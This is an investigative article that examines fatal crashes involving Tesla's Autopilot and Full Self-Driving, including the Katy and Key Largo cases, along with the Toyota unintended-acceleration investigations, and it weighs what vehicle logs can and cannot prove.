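At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 near Lake Mary, Florida, where traffic moves at 65 mph. The driver of an articulated lorry tried to avoid the Tesla but clipped its rear, pushing it into the side of another lorry. The first lorry hit a guardrail and overturned. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died at the scene, and the Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

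Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matches this death to a report whose time, once converted, is within minutes of 9:25 p.m. Tesla listed the car as "Stopped" before the crash, with a speed of 0 mph and driver assistance "Verified Engaged". The police had already established that the car was stationary, so the main new information in the report is that driver assistance was engaged.

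Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford F-350 pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died. flyingpenguin's *AZ Tesla Kills One in Rear-end Crash*, a blog post written soon afterwards, quotes a local report in which the state police identified both vehicles but did not mention that the Tesla had stopped. The blogger had already noticed the resemblance to the Florida crash.

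Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, found that Tesla had again reported a speed of 0 mph and listed the driving system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla also reported clear weather, no unusual road conditions and damage across the whole rear of the car. The claim that the car was stationary is less secure than in the Florida case because it comes from Tesla rather than the police, though Tesla also listed the car's movement as "Stopped".

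Investigators can easily overlook a possible software failure in a stop like this, because the crash looks like any other rear-end collision and they naturally ask whether the driver behind was speeding, tired or distracted. The stopped car's event data recorder may not help. If the car had been standing for ten seconds, a five-second recording would not show why it stopped. Investigators would need longer logs or video from the maker, or a witness who saw the car slow down.

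Electrek mainly suspects phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that NHTSA was already investigating more than 750 complaints of Teslas braking for no reason. But a sudden slowdown is different from a complete stop. If the software stopped the car for a phantom obstacle and kept it there, an alert driver could have pressed the accelerator, so phantom braking alone doesn't explain why the driver didn't move off. The driver may have had too little time, or may have been asleep or ill.

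Illness could also explain the stop without any fault in the software. According to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Full Self-Driving hands back control when a driver ignores its attention warnings. If the driver still does not respond, it brings the car to a controlled stop, possibly in a live lane. If a driver survived a heart attack but died when a lorry hit the stationary car, the software would have contributed to the death while working as designed.

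A car with an unconscious driver is dangerous whether it keeps going or stops in traffic, and to reach the hard shoulder it must change lanes safely. Outsiders cannot easily check how Tesla weighed those risks, since the Dutch vehicle authority kept its safety reasoning confidential at Tesla's request. The Next Web's account concerns the system that the authority approved in April 2026. The two American cars crashed six months before that approval and may have been running different software.

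There may also be an ordinary explanation, such as the driver braking on purpose or the car losing power. Tesla's label makes a long breakdown less likely, because the crash would not have met the 30-second test for a report if the car had been stopped for several minutes with driver assistance off. It would still have met the test if the driver had switched the system off by braking and been hit 20 seconds later.

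Cars with no automation in use also stop in traffic lanes, as happened before the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash. The NTSB found that another driver had swerved around one of the stationary cars moments before the Ford hit it. Some drivers avoid a stationary car, so the reason it stopped only partly explains a death. For the crashes on Interstate 4 and Loop 202, investigators also need to know what the drivers behind could see and how soon they reacted.

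### Batavia: who made the left turn

At about 4:19 p.m. on 25 March 2026, a Tesla Model Y turning left in Batavia, Illinois, collided with an oncoming Dodge pickup. A passenger in the Tesla, a 37-year-old teacher, died. The public account described an ordinary crash at a junction and did not mention driver assistance. According to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, Tesla's report lists a 2026 Model Y "Making Left Turn" at 24 mph, with driver assistance "Verified Engaged". Tesla also reported having event data recorder data, telematics and video.

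Tesla logged the crash at 12:54 UTC, which was 7:54 a.m. in Illinois, more than eight hours before the time the police gave. Electrek notes the discrepancy and relies instead on the town, month, car model, left turn into a pickup, and death. That combination is unusual enough to make the match probable, and somebody may have entered the wrong time. But the matching method is somewhat less convincing if times count as evidence only when they agree.

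Electrek also infers that the car was using Full Self-Driving, because basic Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and does not turn it into a side street. That follows if the software was on during the turn. But the driver could have used Autopilot on the approach, then taken over at the junction and turned by hand, and under the 30-second rule Tesla would still have had to report the system as engaged. The public filing therefore does not fully support the article's headline.

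If the software turned across the pickup's path, investigators need to know whether it detected the pickup, how it estimated the gap and whether the driver had time to brake. If the driver made the turn, the software may have had no part in the death. Video from the car and a log of steering commands and driver inputs would probably show which account is correct.

Batavia police told Electrek that the crash was still under investigation and that the Kane County State's Attorney was reviewing the case. No one had been charged when the article appeared. Electrek had told the police about Tesla's filing, so the investigators knew to ask about the software.

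### The other matches

Several later matches involve cars that ran off the road. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Electrek) covers one in Missouri, and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers the one in Vineland. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) matched four fatal crashes for July 2026, including one in Maryland that killed three people.

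| Crash | What police or the press reported | What Tesla's filing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pattonsburg, Missouri, April 2025 | A car "veered off" an interstate and hit a guardrail, killing the driver | Driver assistance engaged, without the "verified" label; 73 mph in a 70 mph zone |
| Moraine, Ohio, July 2025 | A car and a three-wheeled motorcycle collided at a junction, killing the rider | Verified engaged; 49 mph |
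| Near Vinemont, Alabama, December 2025 | A car left the road, hit two trees and caught fire, killing the driver | Verified engaged; 55 mph |
| Upper Marlboro, Maryland, July 2026 | A Tesla carrying a rideshare passenger turned left across a motorcycle's path, killing her and both people on the motorcycle | Verified engaged; left turn at 20 mph |
| Vineland, New Jersey, August 2026 | A driver "lost control", crossed the median and hit an SUV, killing its driver | Verified engaged |

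Leaving the lane or road is the largest category among Tesla's reports that disclose the car's movement before the crash, according to Electrek. This gives engineers a reason to look for a fault in how the software follows the road. But they can't tell from the count alone whether the software failed or the driver fell asleep, became ill or made a mistake after switching the system off.

The matched crashes also cannot show how dangerous the software is. Electrek selected deaths that Tesla had already reported and that the press had not connected with driver assistance, so the list has no comparison group. Tesla's July total of 236 crashes was its highest monthly total, and its total for the first half of 2026 was 826, up 73 per cent from 476 in the same months of 2025. Electrek acknowledges that crashes would rise if people drove more miles on the system, even if each mile had become safer,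 and Tesla publishes no mileage that outsiders can audit.

### Tesla's response and the missing records

Electrek's articles on the Clute, Interstate 4 and Batavia crashes quote no explanation from Tesla. Tesla says it redacts its reports because publication would cause it financial harm. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) notes that Tesla did not answer journalists' requests for comment on the Katy crash, but that its head of AI software wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system.

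Electrek sees a pattern in which Tesla releases data that clear its software and hides the rest. Tesla did handle the Katy crash differently, and selective disclosure would give the public a distorted picture. But such a pattern is weak evidence about any particular crash. Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its reports, presumably including many in which the driver was at fault, so the redaction of the Clute report is no sign that the software failed there.

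How much the police knew is also uncertain. Electrek writes that investigators probably did not know that driver assistance was on in several of these crashes. It bases this mostly on news reports and police statements that do not mention the software, many of them issued soon after the crash. Officers could have learned about the software later, or known about it and not told reporters. In the Moraine case, Tesla's filing indicates that the company has the police report, which may identify the car correctly even though the newspapers did not.

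Police crash reports could confirm the exact time, the vehicle identification number and whether anyone had examined the software. Electrek has requested records from several agencies, including the Moraine police and the state police who investigated the Buena Vista, Vinemont and Pattonsburg crashes. Its October list did not cite any police, court or NHTSA finding that confirmed or corrected a match, and the reply from Batavia did not confirm or correct one either.

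Electrek also asked those agencies whether Tesla had given them the car's raw data or only its own interpretation. An officer who is told only that the driver pressed the accelerator has to trust Tesla's account of its own car. With the raw pedal, steering and command data, an independent engineer could check whether Tesla was right.

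## Driver's foot or software: Katy in 2026 and Toyota in 2009–2013

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and through the front wall of a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself, but Tesla said he had pressed the accelerator to the floor. The main evidence for Tesla's account is the car's own record of the pedal, so the case depends partly on how far investigators can trust it.

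### Claims about the Katy crash

The first official account seemed to support the driver. According to KTBB (2026), the Harris County Sheriff's Office said he had been operating the car "with an automated driving assistance system". NHTSA opened a special investigation on 22 June. Later that day Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) quotes him as adding that the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash".

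Transport Topics reported this as a claim that the system "wasn't engaged", which is different from saying it was overridden. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) explains that in Tesla's older Autopilot, pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings on. The law professor who wrote it was not sure that Full Self-Driving works the same way, but thought "overridden" was probably somewhat misleading.

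Avila's family sued the driver and Tesla on 23 June. Covering Katy News reported that their amended petition offers two theories: the car failed to recognise the end of the street, or it accelerated without a command.

On 1 July prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. Two weeks later, the NTSB's preliminary report stated that Full Self-Driving was engaged, that the driver had overridden it with the accelerator and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

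Some of the coverage went further than the NTSB had. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) said in its headline that a human had been steering, but the NTSB had described only the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said the finding cleared Tesla's software, though the NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the crash and had not determined the cause.

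### The last minute

The driver was delivering food for DoorDash. With his consent, investigators downloaded video, steering, pedal and speed data from the car. KPRC (2026) and Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describe the sequence that investigators gave in the court records:

1. At about 8:02 p.m. the driver finished a delivery. Video showed him walking normally back to the car, which then drove under Full Self-Driving.
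2. The car slowed almost to a stop, and he pressed the accelerator to move it along.
3. The car signalled left for a side street and its steering wheel began to turn left. The accelerator went down again, the wheel turned back to the right, and the car carried on along the road it was on.
4. The accelerator reading climbed to 100 per cent. The car reached 73 mph, hit a kerb, left the ground and struck the house.

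The data showed no braking in the final minute. Investigators found no stuck accelerator, no floor mat in the way and no mechanical malfunction that would explain the crash.

If the pedal record is right, the driver set the speed with his foot and was wrong to say that the car was driving itself. The record does not show who was steering. The wheel turned away from the side street, but the published accounts do not make clear whether the driver pulled it or the software abandoned the turn. A log of the force his hands applied to the wheel could show which happened.

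The accounts also differ about the accelerator pedal. Fox 26 Houston reported that it reached 100 per cent within six seconds, and KPRC reported that the driver increased the pressure steadily. But Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* says the pedal was fully pressed for about six seconds. Someone who stamps on the wrong pedal would probably push it down at once, so the exact record of the pedal's position matters in judging whether the driver did that.

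### Why the pedal went down

The driver may have wanted to go faster. Investigators found searches from May on his phone, including "tesla fsd too timid". Electrek notes that many drivers using the software press the accelerator to make the car leave stop signs sooner. Impatience is therefore a good explanation for the first press, but it doesn't explain well why he would accelerate towards a house at the end of a street.

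Electrek thinks he panicked and hit the wrong pedal. Engineers call this pedal misapplication, in which the driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, then presses harder when the car speeds up. That would explain the lack of braking, the 100 per cent reading and the pedal staying down after the impact. The steady increase in pressure fits less well, though it does not rule out a mistake.

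He may also have been unconscious. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police that he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, he tested negative for alcohol and common street drugs, and he denied feeling ill beforehand. Those results make illness less likely, but a person can faint briefly and still have normal test results. A limp leg could hold a pedal down, but that would not explain who or what turned the wheel. The Model 3 has a cabin camera, and video of his face would help, but KPRC's list of the evidence mentions only dashcam and exterior video.

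The reason matters to the criminal case because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, meaning the driver knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Someone who fainted without warning, or sincerely believed he was braking, would have a strong defence. The offence carries two to 20 years in prison. In mid-July, Covering Katy News reported that the driver was still in jail, with bond set at $150,000 and a court date of 10 August. As of early December, the NTSB did not appear to have published its final report.

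Tesla's design could have contributed even if the driver pressed the pedal. Marquette University Law School points to an earlier fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which the driver had his foot on the accelerator. The car detected that it was leaving the drivable area but did not warn him or brake. Investigators in Katy need to know whether the Model 3 detected the end of the street, and whether Tesla had designed it to brake even while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

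Electrek also argues that software that is sometimes slow and sometimes fast teaches drivers to keep a foot over the accelerator, and doubts that the crash would have happened without the software. This is plausible, but people also press the wrong pedal in cars with no automation, so investigators can't assume that the driver would have braked correctly in such a car.

### The empty driver's seat in Spring

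Five years earlier, officials had wrongly suggested that a Tesla had crashed with nobody at the wheel. On 17 April 2021, a Model S left a residential road in Spring, another Houston suburb, hit a tree and burned. Both men in the car died. Rescuers found the driver's seat empty and the 59-year-old owner in the back. According to CleanTechnica (2021), the local constable, Mark Herman, said officials were "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat. He was more careful in a statement quoted by The Dallas Express, saying that the investigation was not complete.

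In May, the NTSB (2021) reported that the fire had destroyed the car's main storage device and damaged the module containing the event data recorder. The agency's laboratory repaired and read the recorder with help from the module's manufacturer. According to an NTSB statement quoted by InsideEVs, the data showed that people were sitting in both front seats with their belts buckled, that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8 per cent, and that the car had reached 67 mph. CleanTechnica had been right to doubt the constable, though it had also written, incorrectly, that neither man was wearing a seat belt.

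Besides the recorder, the NTSB had home security video that showed the owner getting into the driver's seat and the other man sitting beside him. The car then travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. In an October 2021 update, the NTSB reported that an impact had bent the steering wheel. The agency's final explanation was that the driver hit the airbag, bent the wheel and moved to the back seat after the crash (Krisher, 2023, *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*).

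Investigators also drove an identical car on the same road. Automatic steering was unavailable there because the road had no lane lines. Cruise control worked only up to about 30 mph, and Electrek reported that it accelerated more gently than the crashed car had. The test helps check the pedal reading because it compares the crashed car's motion with what the software could have produced.

The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* attributes the crash to speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. Shepardson and Jin add that the agency's review of the data found no use of Autopilot while he owned the car.

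### From the pedal to the recorder

Covering Katy News wrote that the NTSB had "independently" confirmed Tesla's account of the Katy crash. The NTSB is independent of Tesla, but both relied on electronic data from the same car. If the car's record of the pedal was wrong, both would have repeated the error.

A cable used to connect the accelerator to the throttle, the valve that lets air into a petrol engine. Most modern cars use electronics instead, in roughly this order:

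1. Sensors at the pedal turn its position into voltages. There are normally two sensors, so that a computer can compare them.
2. The engine computer converts the voltages into a pedal position.
3. The computer uses that position, along with requests from systems such as cruise control, to decide how far to open the throttle. In an electric car it decides how much force the motor should produce.
4. The computer sends the pedal position over the car's internal network to the event data recorder.

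The recorder stores a number sent by another computer, and neither device measures the driver's foot directly. Whether an error shows up in the log therefore depends on where in the chain it occurs.

| What went wrong | What the log would show | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver pressed the wrong pedal | A pressed accelerator and no braking, both correct | Video of the driver's feet; dark brake lights |
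| A floor mat or sticky pedal held the accelerator down | A pressed accelerator, correct about the pedal but not the foot | Inspection of the pedal and mat |
| The sensors produced a false signal | A pressed accelerator, which is wrong | Raw voltages from both sensors; a laboratory test of the pedal |
| Software corrupted the pedal position before sending it to the recorder | A pressed accelerator, which is wrong | A copy of the computer's memory; readings taken earlier in the chain |
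| Software opened the throttle by mistake after reading the pedal correctly | A released accelerator while the car speeds up | The log itself, from the mismatch |
| The computer stopped updating the pedal position | An old reading repeated, whatever the driver did | A reading that stays frozen while other data change |

This helps separate the two theories in the Katy lawsuit. If Full Self-Driving had missed the end of the street and set the speed to 73 mph, the log should show a released pedal, as in the fifth row. A reading of 100 per cent is therefore strong evidence against that theory. The other theory, that the car accelerated by itself, can be true only if something also produced a false pedal reading.

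Tesla has argued that the pedal remained down after the impact because the driver was controlling the car. The pedal's position is weak evidence of that, because a false signal could also continue after an impact, and an unconscious driver's foot could keep the pedal down.

Other families have made similar claims. Fortune (2025) describes a sudden-acceleration lawsuit over a 2023 Model 3 crash in Tacoma, Washington, that killed Wendy Dennis. In January 2021 NHTSA refused a petition to investigate sudden acceleration in Teslas, finding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in the crashes it reviewed. That finding makes pedal error a more likely explanation in any new case, but NHTSA relied heavily on the cars' own logs to reach it.

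### The federal study of Toyota

US investigators had faced the same problem on a much larger scale with Toyota. According to HuffPost, the company recalled cars in late 2009 because floor mats could trap the accelerator, and again in early 2010 because some pedals could stick. The recalls covered nearly 8 million cars in the US, and at least 50 reported deaths were linked to the problem, according to *NASA Study Clears Electronics in 2010 Toyota Recall*. Some safety experts suspected that the electronics were also at fault, and in March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA's engineers to examine them.

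NASA tested the circuits and analysed more than 280,000 lines of software. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) covers pedal control and throttle control separately, and examines possible faults and how the system would respond to them. The engineers were looking for a fault that could open the throttle wide, defeat the safety checks and leave no stored fault code, because an electronic explanation of the crashes seemed to require one.

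NASA did not find an electronic cause for dangerous unintended acceleration in Toyotas, but it did find failures that could make an engine idle fast, hesitate or surge, sometimes without storing a fault code. The driver could end these by releasing the accelerator, or overcome them with the brakes. NASA also found tin whiskers, tiny metal crystals that can cause short circuits, in pedal sensors. David Strickland, then head of NHTSA, later wrote that it would take several such shorts to open the throttle wide, and that investigators had not found this in customers' cars.

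NHTSA read the event data recorders of cars whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration. It inspected 58 vehicles and set 18 aside. One of the remaining 40 had a trapped pedal. NHTSA found no mechanical or electronic cause in the other 39 and concluded that the drivers had most likely pressed the wrong pedal. Ronald Medford, NHTSA's deputy head, gave the same explanation in The Motor Report's *Toyota US*. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the recorder readings led NHTSA to study whether better pedal design could reduce these mistakes.

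NHTSA depended on Toyota's equipment to read the recorders, so it also had to check that it was reading them properly. One supplement to its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) covers its comparison of ten Toyota readers. If all ten gave the same results, they were probably decoding the stored numbers consistently, but the results would also match if the engine computer had sent the recorder a false number.

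Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". NASA had concluded more cautiously, in a report quoted by IEEE Spectrum, that the electronics were an unlikely cause of large throttle openings, but that failing to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". According to a further passage in The Legal Examiner, the system was too complex for anyone to prove it could never cause sudden acceleration.

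NHTSA's case for pedal misapplication rested partly on elimination. If investigators find no trapped pedal, damaged part or fault code, driver error is the remaining explanation. This works well for faults that leave traces but less well for software, because a computer can fail, restart and run normally afterwards. Safety Research & Strategies' *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) made the related criticism that Toyota's throttle could open without triggering a fault code. The National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* examined whether the criteria from NHTSA's much older study of sudden acceleration were still relevant for electronic throttles.

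Even so, the recorder readings support the wrong-pedal explanation for most of the 39 crashes. Drivers are known to make this mistake, and it explains why the recorders show the accelerator pressed and the brake unused. A hidden electronic fault would have to both open the throttle and make the log look like a driver's mistake in crash after crash.

### The software evidence in *Bookout v. Toyota*

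In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, she could not slow it down. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks, one about 100 feet long. The car hit an embankment, badly injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the 2013 trial, Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, while the plaintiffs blamed the throttle software.

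Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who had studied Toyota's source code under tight security. He testified that the engine computer divided its work into tasks, and that one task both calculated the throttle opening and ran several of the safety checks. A single changed bit in the computer's memory could stop that task while the rest of the computer kept running. The throttle could then stay open after the driver released the accelerator. A separate monitor was supposed to detect a failed computer, but Barr said it could miss the loss of this task.

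Barr's team caused this failure in test cars by changing bits on purpose. Barr also told the jury that the Camry's memory lacked a form of error protection NASA thought it had. If so, NASA underestimated how easily a stray error could affect the throttle.

The tests showed that the failure was possible, but not how often it happened on the road or whether it happened to Bookout. Nobody recovered a record of the failure from her car, and switching off the ignition would have erased any evidence from its memory. The skid marks show that she was trying to stop, but not where her right foot was. A frightened driver could pull the parking brake while pressing the accelerator, mistaking it for the brake pedal.

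In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which made punitive damages possible, but the two sides settled before the jury set an amount. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict and continued to deny that its electronics had caused such crashes.

The verdict conflicts with NASA's findings less than it may seem to. NASA had not found proof that the electronics caused the reported events. The jury had only to decide whether a defect was more likely than not in one crash, and it had evidence that NASA did not. Barr and NHTSA may both have been right, Barr about the flaw and NHTSA that most drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

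Under Barr's theory, the recorder could have saved an old pedal position if the failed task was the one that updated the position the engine computer sent out. If a different task did that, the log would have shown a released pedal while the engine was still pulling. Investigators therefore need to know which part of the software wrote each entry before they treat it as evidence against the driver.

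### Checking a pedal record

The best checks use evidence that the suspect computer did not record or process. Tyre marks can show that a driver braked, but their absence proves little, because antilock brakes are designed to stop the wheels from locking and may leave faint marks or none. Inspectors can also look for overheated brakes, which would suggest that the driver was braking against the engine.

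Investigators can calculate a car's speed from doorbell video or another car's camera and compare it with the log. For the NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-Off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire, Coral Gables, Florida*, investigators used event data recorder data and video from another car to reconstruct a crash that killed two people. If the speeds agree, the recorder was probably working, but its pedal reading could still be wrong. Brake lights give some independent evidence of whether the driver pressed the brake, although in an electric car they can also come on when the driver releases the accelerator.

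A second pedal sensor can help show whether the driver pressed the pedal if the car saves the raw voltages from both sensors, not just the final pedal percentage. A real press changes both voltages in a known pattern, and a fault in one sensor should break that pattern. This check can fail if a short circuit connects the sensors. Both sensors also send their signals to the same software, so voltages that fit the pattern cannot rule out an error after the signals leave the pedal.

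A raw copy of the computer's memory can show more than a manufacturer's summary, including error counters, software versions and readings that the recorder never received. Investigators need to copy the memory before anyone restarts or repairs the car, and may need the manufacturer's help to decode it. Some memory loses its contents as soon as the power goes off, and fire can destroy the rest, as happened to the main storage device in the Spring, Texas, crash.

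Investigators in Katy have more evidence than the NTSB had in Spring, because the car did not burn and its cameras recorded the approach. They could test the pedal sensors in a laboratory and compare the car's acceleration on video with that of an identical Model 3 at full power. If both results matched the log, a false pedal signal would be very unlikely.

Avila's family wants its own experts to investigate, and its lawyers told Fox 26 Houston that they intend to obtain the "collision snapshot data" and reach their own conclusion. Lawyers for the victims in Key Largo had wanted the same kind of data, but Tesla had said it didn't have any.

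## Key Largo: crash data the maker said it did not have

At about 9:14 p.m. on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along an unlit road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into a couple standing nearby. They had pulled over to see the stars, according to *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

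McGee blamed himself at once. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and told police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. He also mentioned "cruise control". A confession like this gives police a complete explanation of a crash, so they have less reason to ask what the car was doing. Tesla received a detailed record of what the car was doing within minutes of the crash, but the victims' lawyers did not obtain it until October 2024.

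### The collision file

*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla normally receives crash data. The car's computer gathers the data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, then compresses it and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's systems unpack the file and spread its contents across its servers. Tesla can then make an annotated video showing what the car detected and what its software commanded.

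Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that Tesla's logs show the file from McGee's car in storage from 6:16 p.m. Pacific time (9:16 p.m. in Florida), about two minutes after the crash. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, cite court testimony that this deletion was standard practice. Deleting the data saves space in the car, but it left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could open by ordinary means.

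### Five years of requests

In May 2019 Corporal David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's homicide investigator, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to write in it. According to Electrek, the letter did not ask for the snapshot, and Tesla sent call logs and the owner's manual.

In June Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive but told Riso it was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

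Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. When their lawyers began asking for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla found diagnostic logs and video from the forward camera but no snapshot. It concluded that the car had never sent one, and in May 2024 it told the court that it had no more log data to hand over.

That summer the plaintiffs recovered both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. An insurer might have scrapped them with the car. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a wrecked car until they know what happened.

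### Why the deleted file survived

A computer usually deletes a file by removing its entry from an index of where files are stored. The contents stay on the memory chip, in space that the computer now treats as free, until new data overwrite them or the computer clears the space. If the computer loses power before then, the deleted contents can survive for years.

Switching the computer back on is therefore risky. It may immediately save new logs, install updates or clean up its memory, and any of these could destroy the deleted file. An examiner instead copies every bit on the chip, including the space marked as free, and searches this forensic copy, leaving the original alone.

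Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms that let him extract the data himself. In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The data survived partly by luck, because powering up the computer at the service centre in 2019 could have overwritten it.

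The copy also contained the snapshot's name, its location on Tesla's servers and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A file on Tesla's servers with the same checksum would almost certainly be the one the car had sent. Electrek reports that Tesla admitted in May 2025 that it had the file, but the court's order of 14 April already records that admission.

### What the car had detected

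The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists facts neither side disputed. The car detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave McGee no audible warning of any of them and did not apply its emergency brakes.

At a steady 62 mph, the car covered about 91 feet a second, so distances in the court order and press accounts can be converted to times.

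| Distance from the crash | Time left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | McGee could have seen the junction if he had looked up |
| More than 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | The radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | The annotated video shows a detected vehicle |
| About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert, with no reason recorded |
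| About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | The annotated video shows a detected pedestrian |

Both sides used the annotated video at trial, and both were right about what the data showed. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, emphasised that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. The video also showed the software planning a path through the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told jurors that the data were "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because they proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

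The timings do not establish that automatic braking would have saved Benavides Leon. A car going 62 mph needs very roughly 160 feet to stop on a dry road under full braking. Braking at the first detection on the video might have barely avoided the Tahoe or greatly softened the impact, and braking at the radar's alleged detection would have left ample room to stop. Tesla replied that it had designed emergency braking only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that none of the top-rated 2019 cars it tested could have avoided the collision. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' crash engineer, had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated.

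McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. As in Katy, this did not switch everything off. Both sides agreed that he pressed the pedal no more than 20 per cent and that Autopilot remained engaged, but they disagreed about whether emergency braking was still available. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a warning that its cruise control would not brake.

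### Lost or hidden

Tesla said it had looked for the snapshot in the usual way. Its index lists each file under the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer, and its storage system uses a second number for the trip. Tesla searched for both numbers, found neither and assumed the file had never arrived. Smith later called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file, steering the police away from it and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect in Autopilot as proved. She refused, finding too little evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and described a "negligent failure" to find it in time. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data, and noted that they had everything they needed three months before the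 trial.

Testimony from a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team indicated that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Yet Tesla still had the data. Somebody may have removed the index entries but left the contents, which would also explain why Tesla's searches failed. Even so, that would not show whether the person was clearing space or concealing evidence.

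CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) shows that a state-court judge sanctioned Tesla for failing to hand over battery and underbody test reports in a case about the 2021 crash near Coral Gables. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes this October 2025 order, which it says was for "willful" violations, to the judge in the Key Largo trial. That wrongly suggests that a judge had ruled against Tesla on the Key Largo data. The order is a reason to check Tesla's searches carefully, but it does not prove that the company hid the Key Largo file.

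Whatever the reason, the police and the families could not check Tesla's statement themselves, because only Tesla could search its servers. The proof that the statement was wrong came from a computer Tesla did not have. greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today, so such proof may be harder to get again.

### One-third of the fault

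In June 2025 Bloom dismissed the claim that this particular car had a manufacturing defect, so the jury did not have to decide whether a part had failed. She let the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. McGee's admission did not end the case, because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

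The plaintiffs criticised three parts of the design:

- Autopilot worked on a county road with cross traffic, although the manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.
- It checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.
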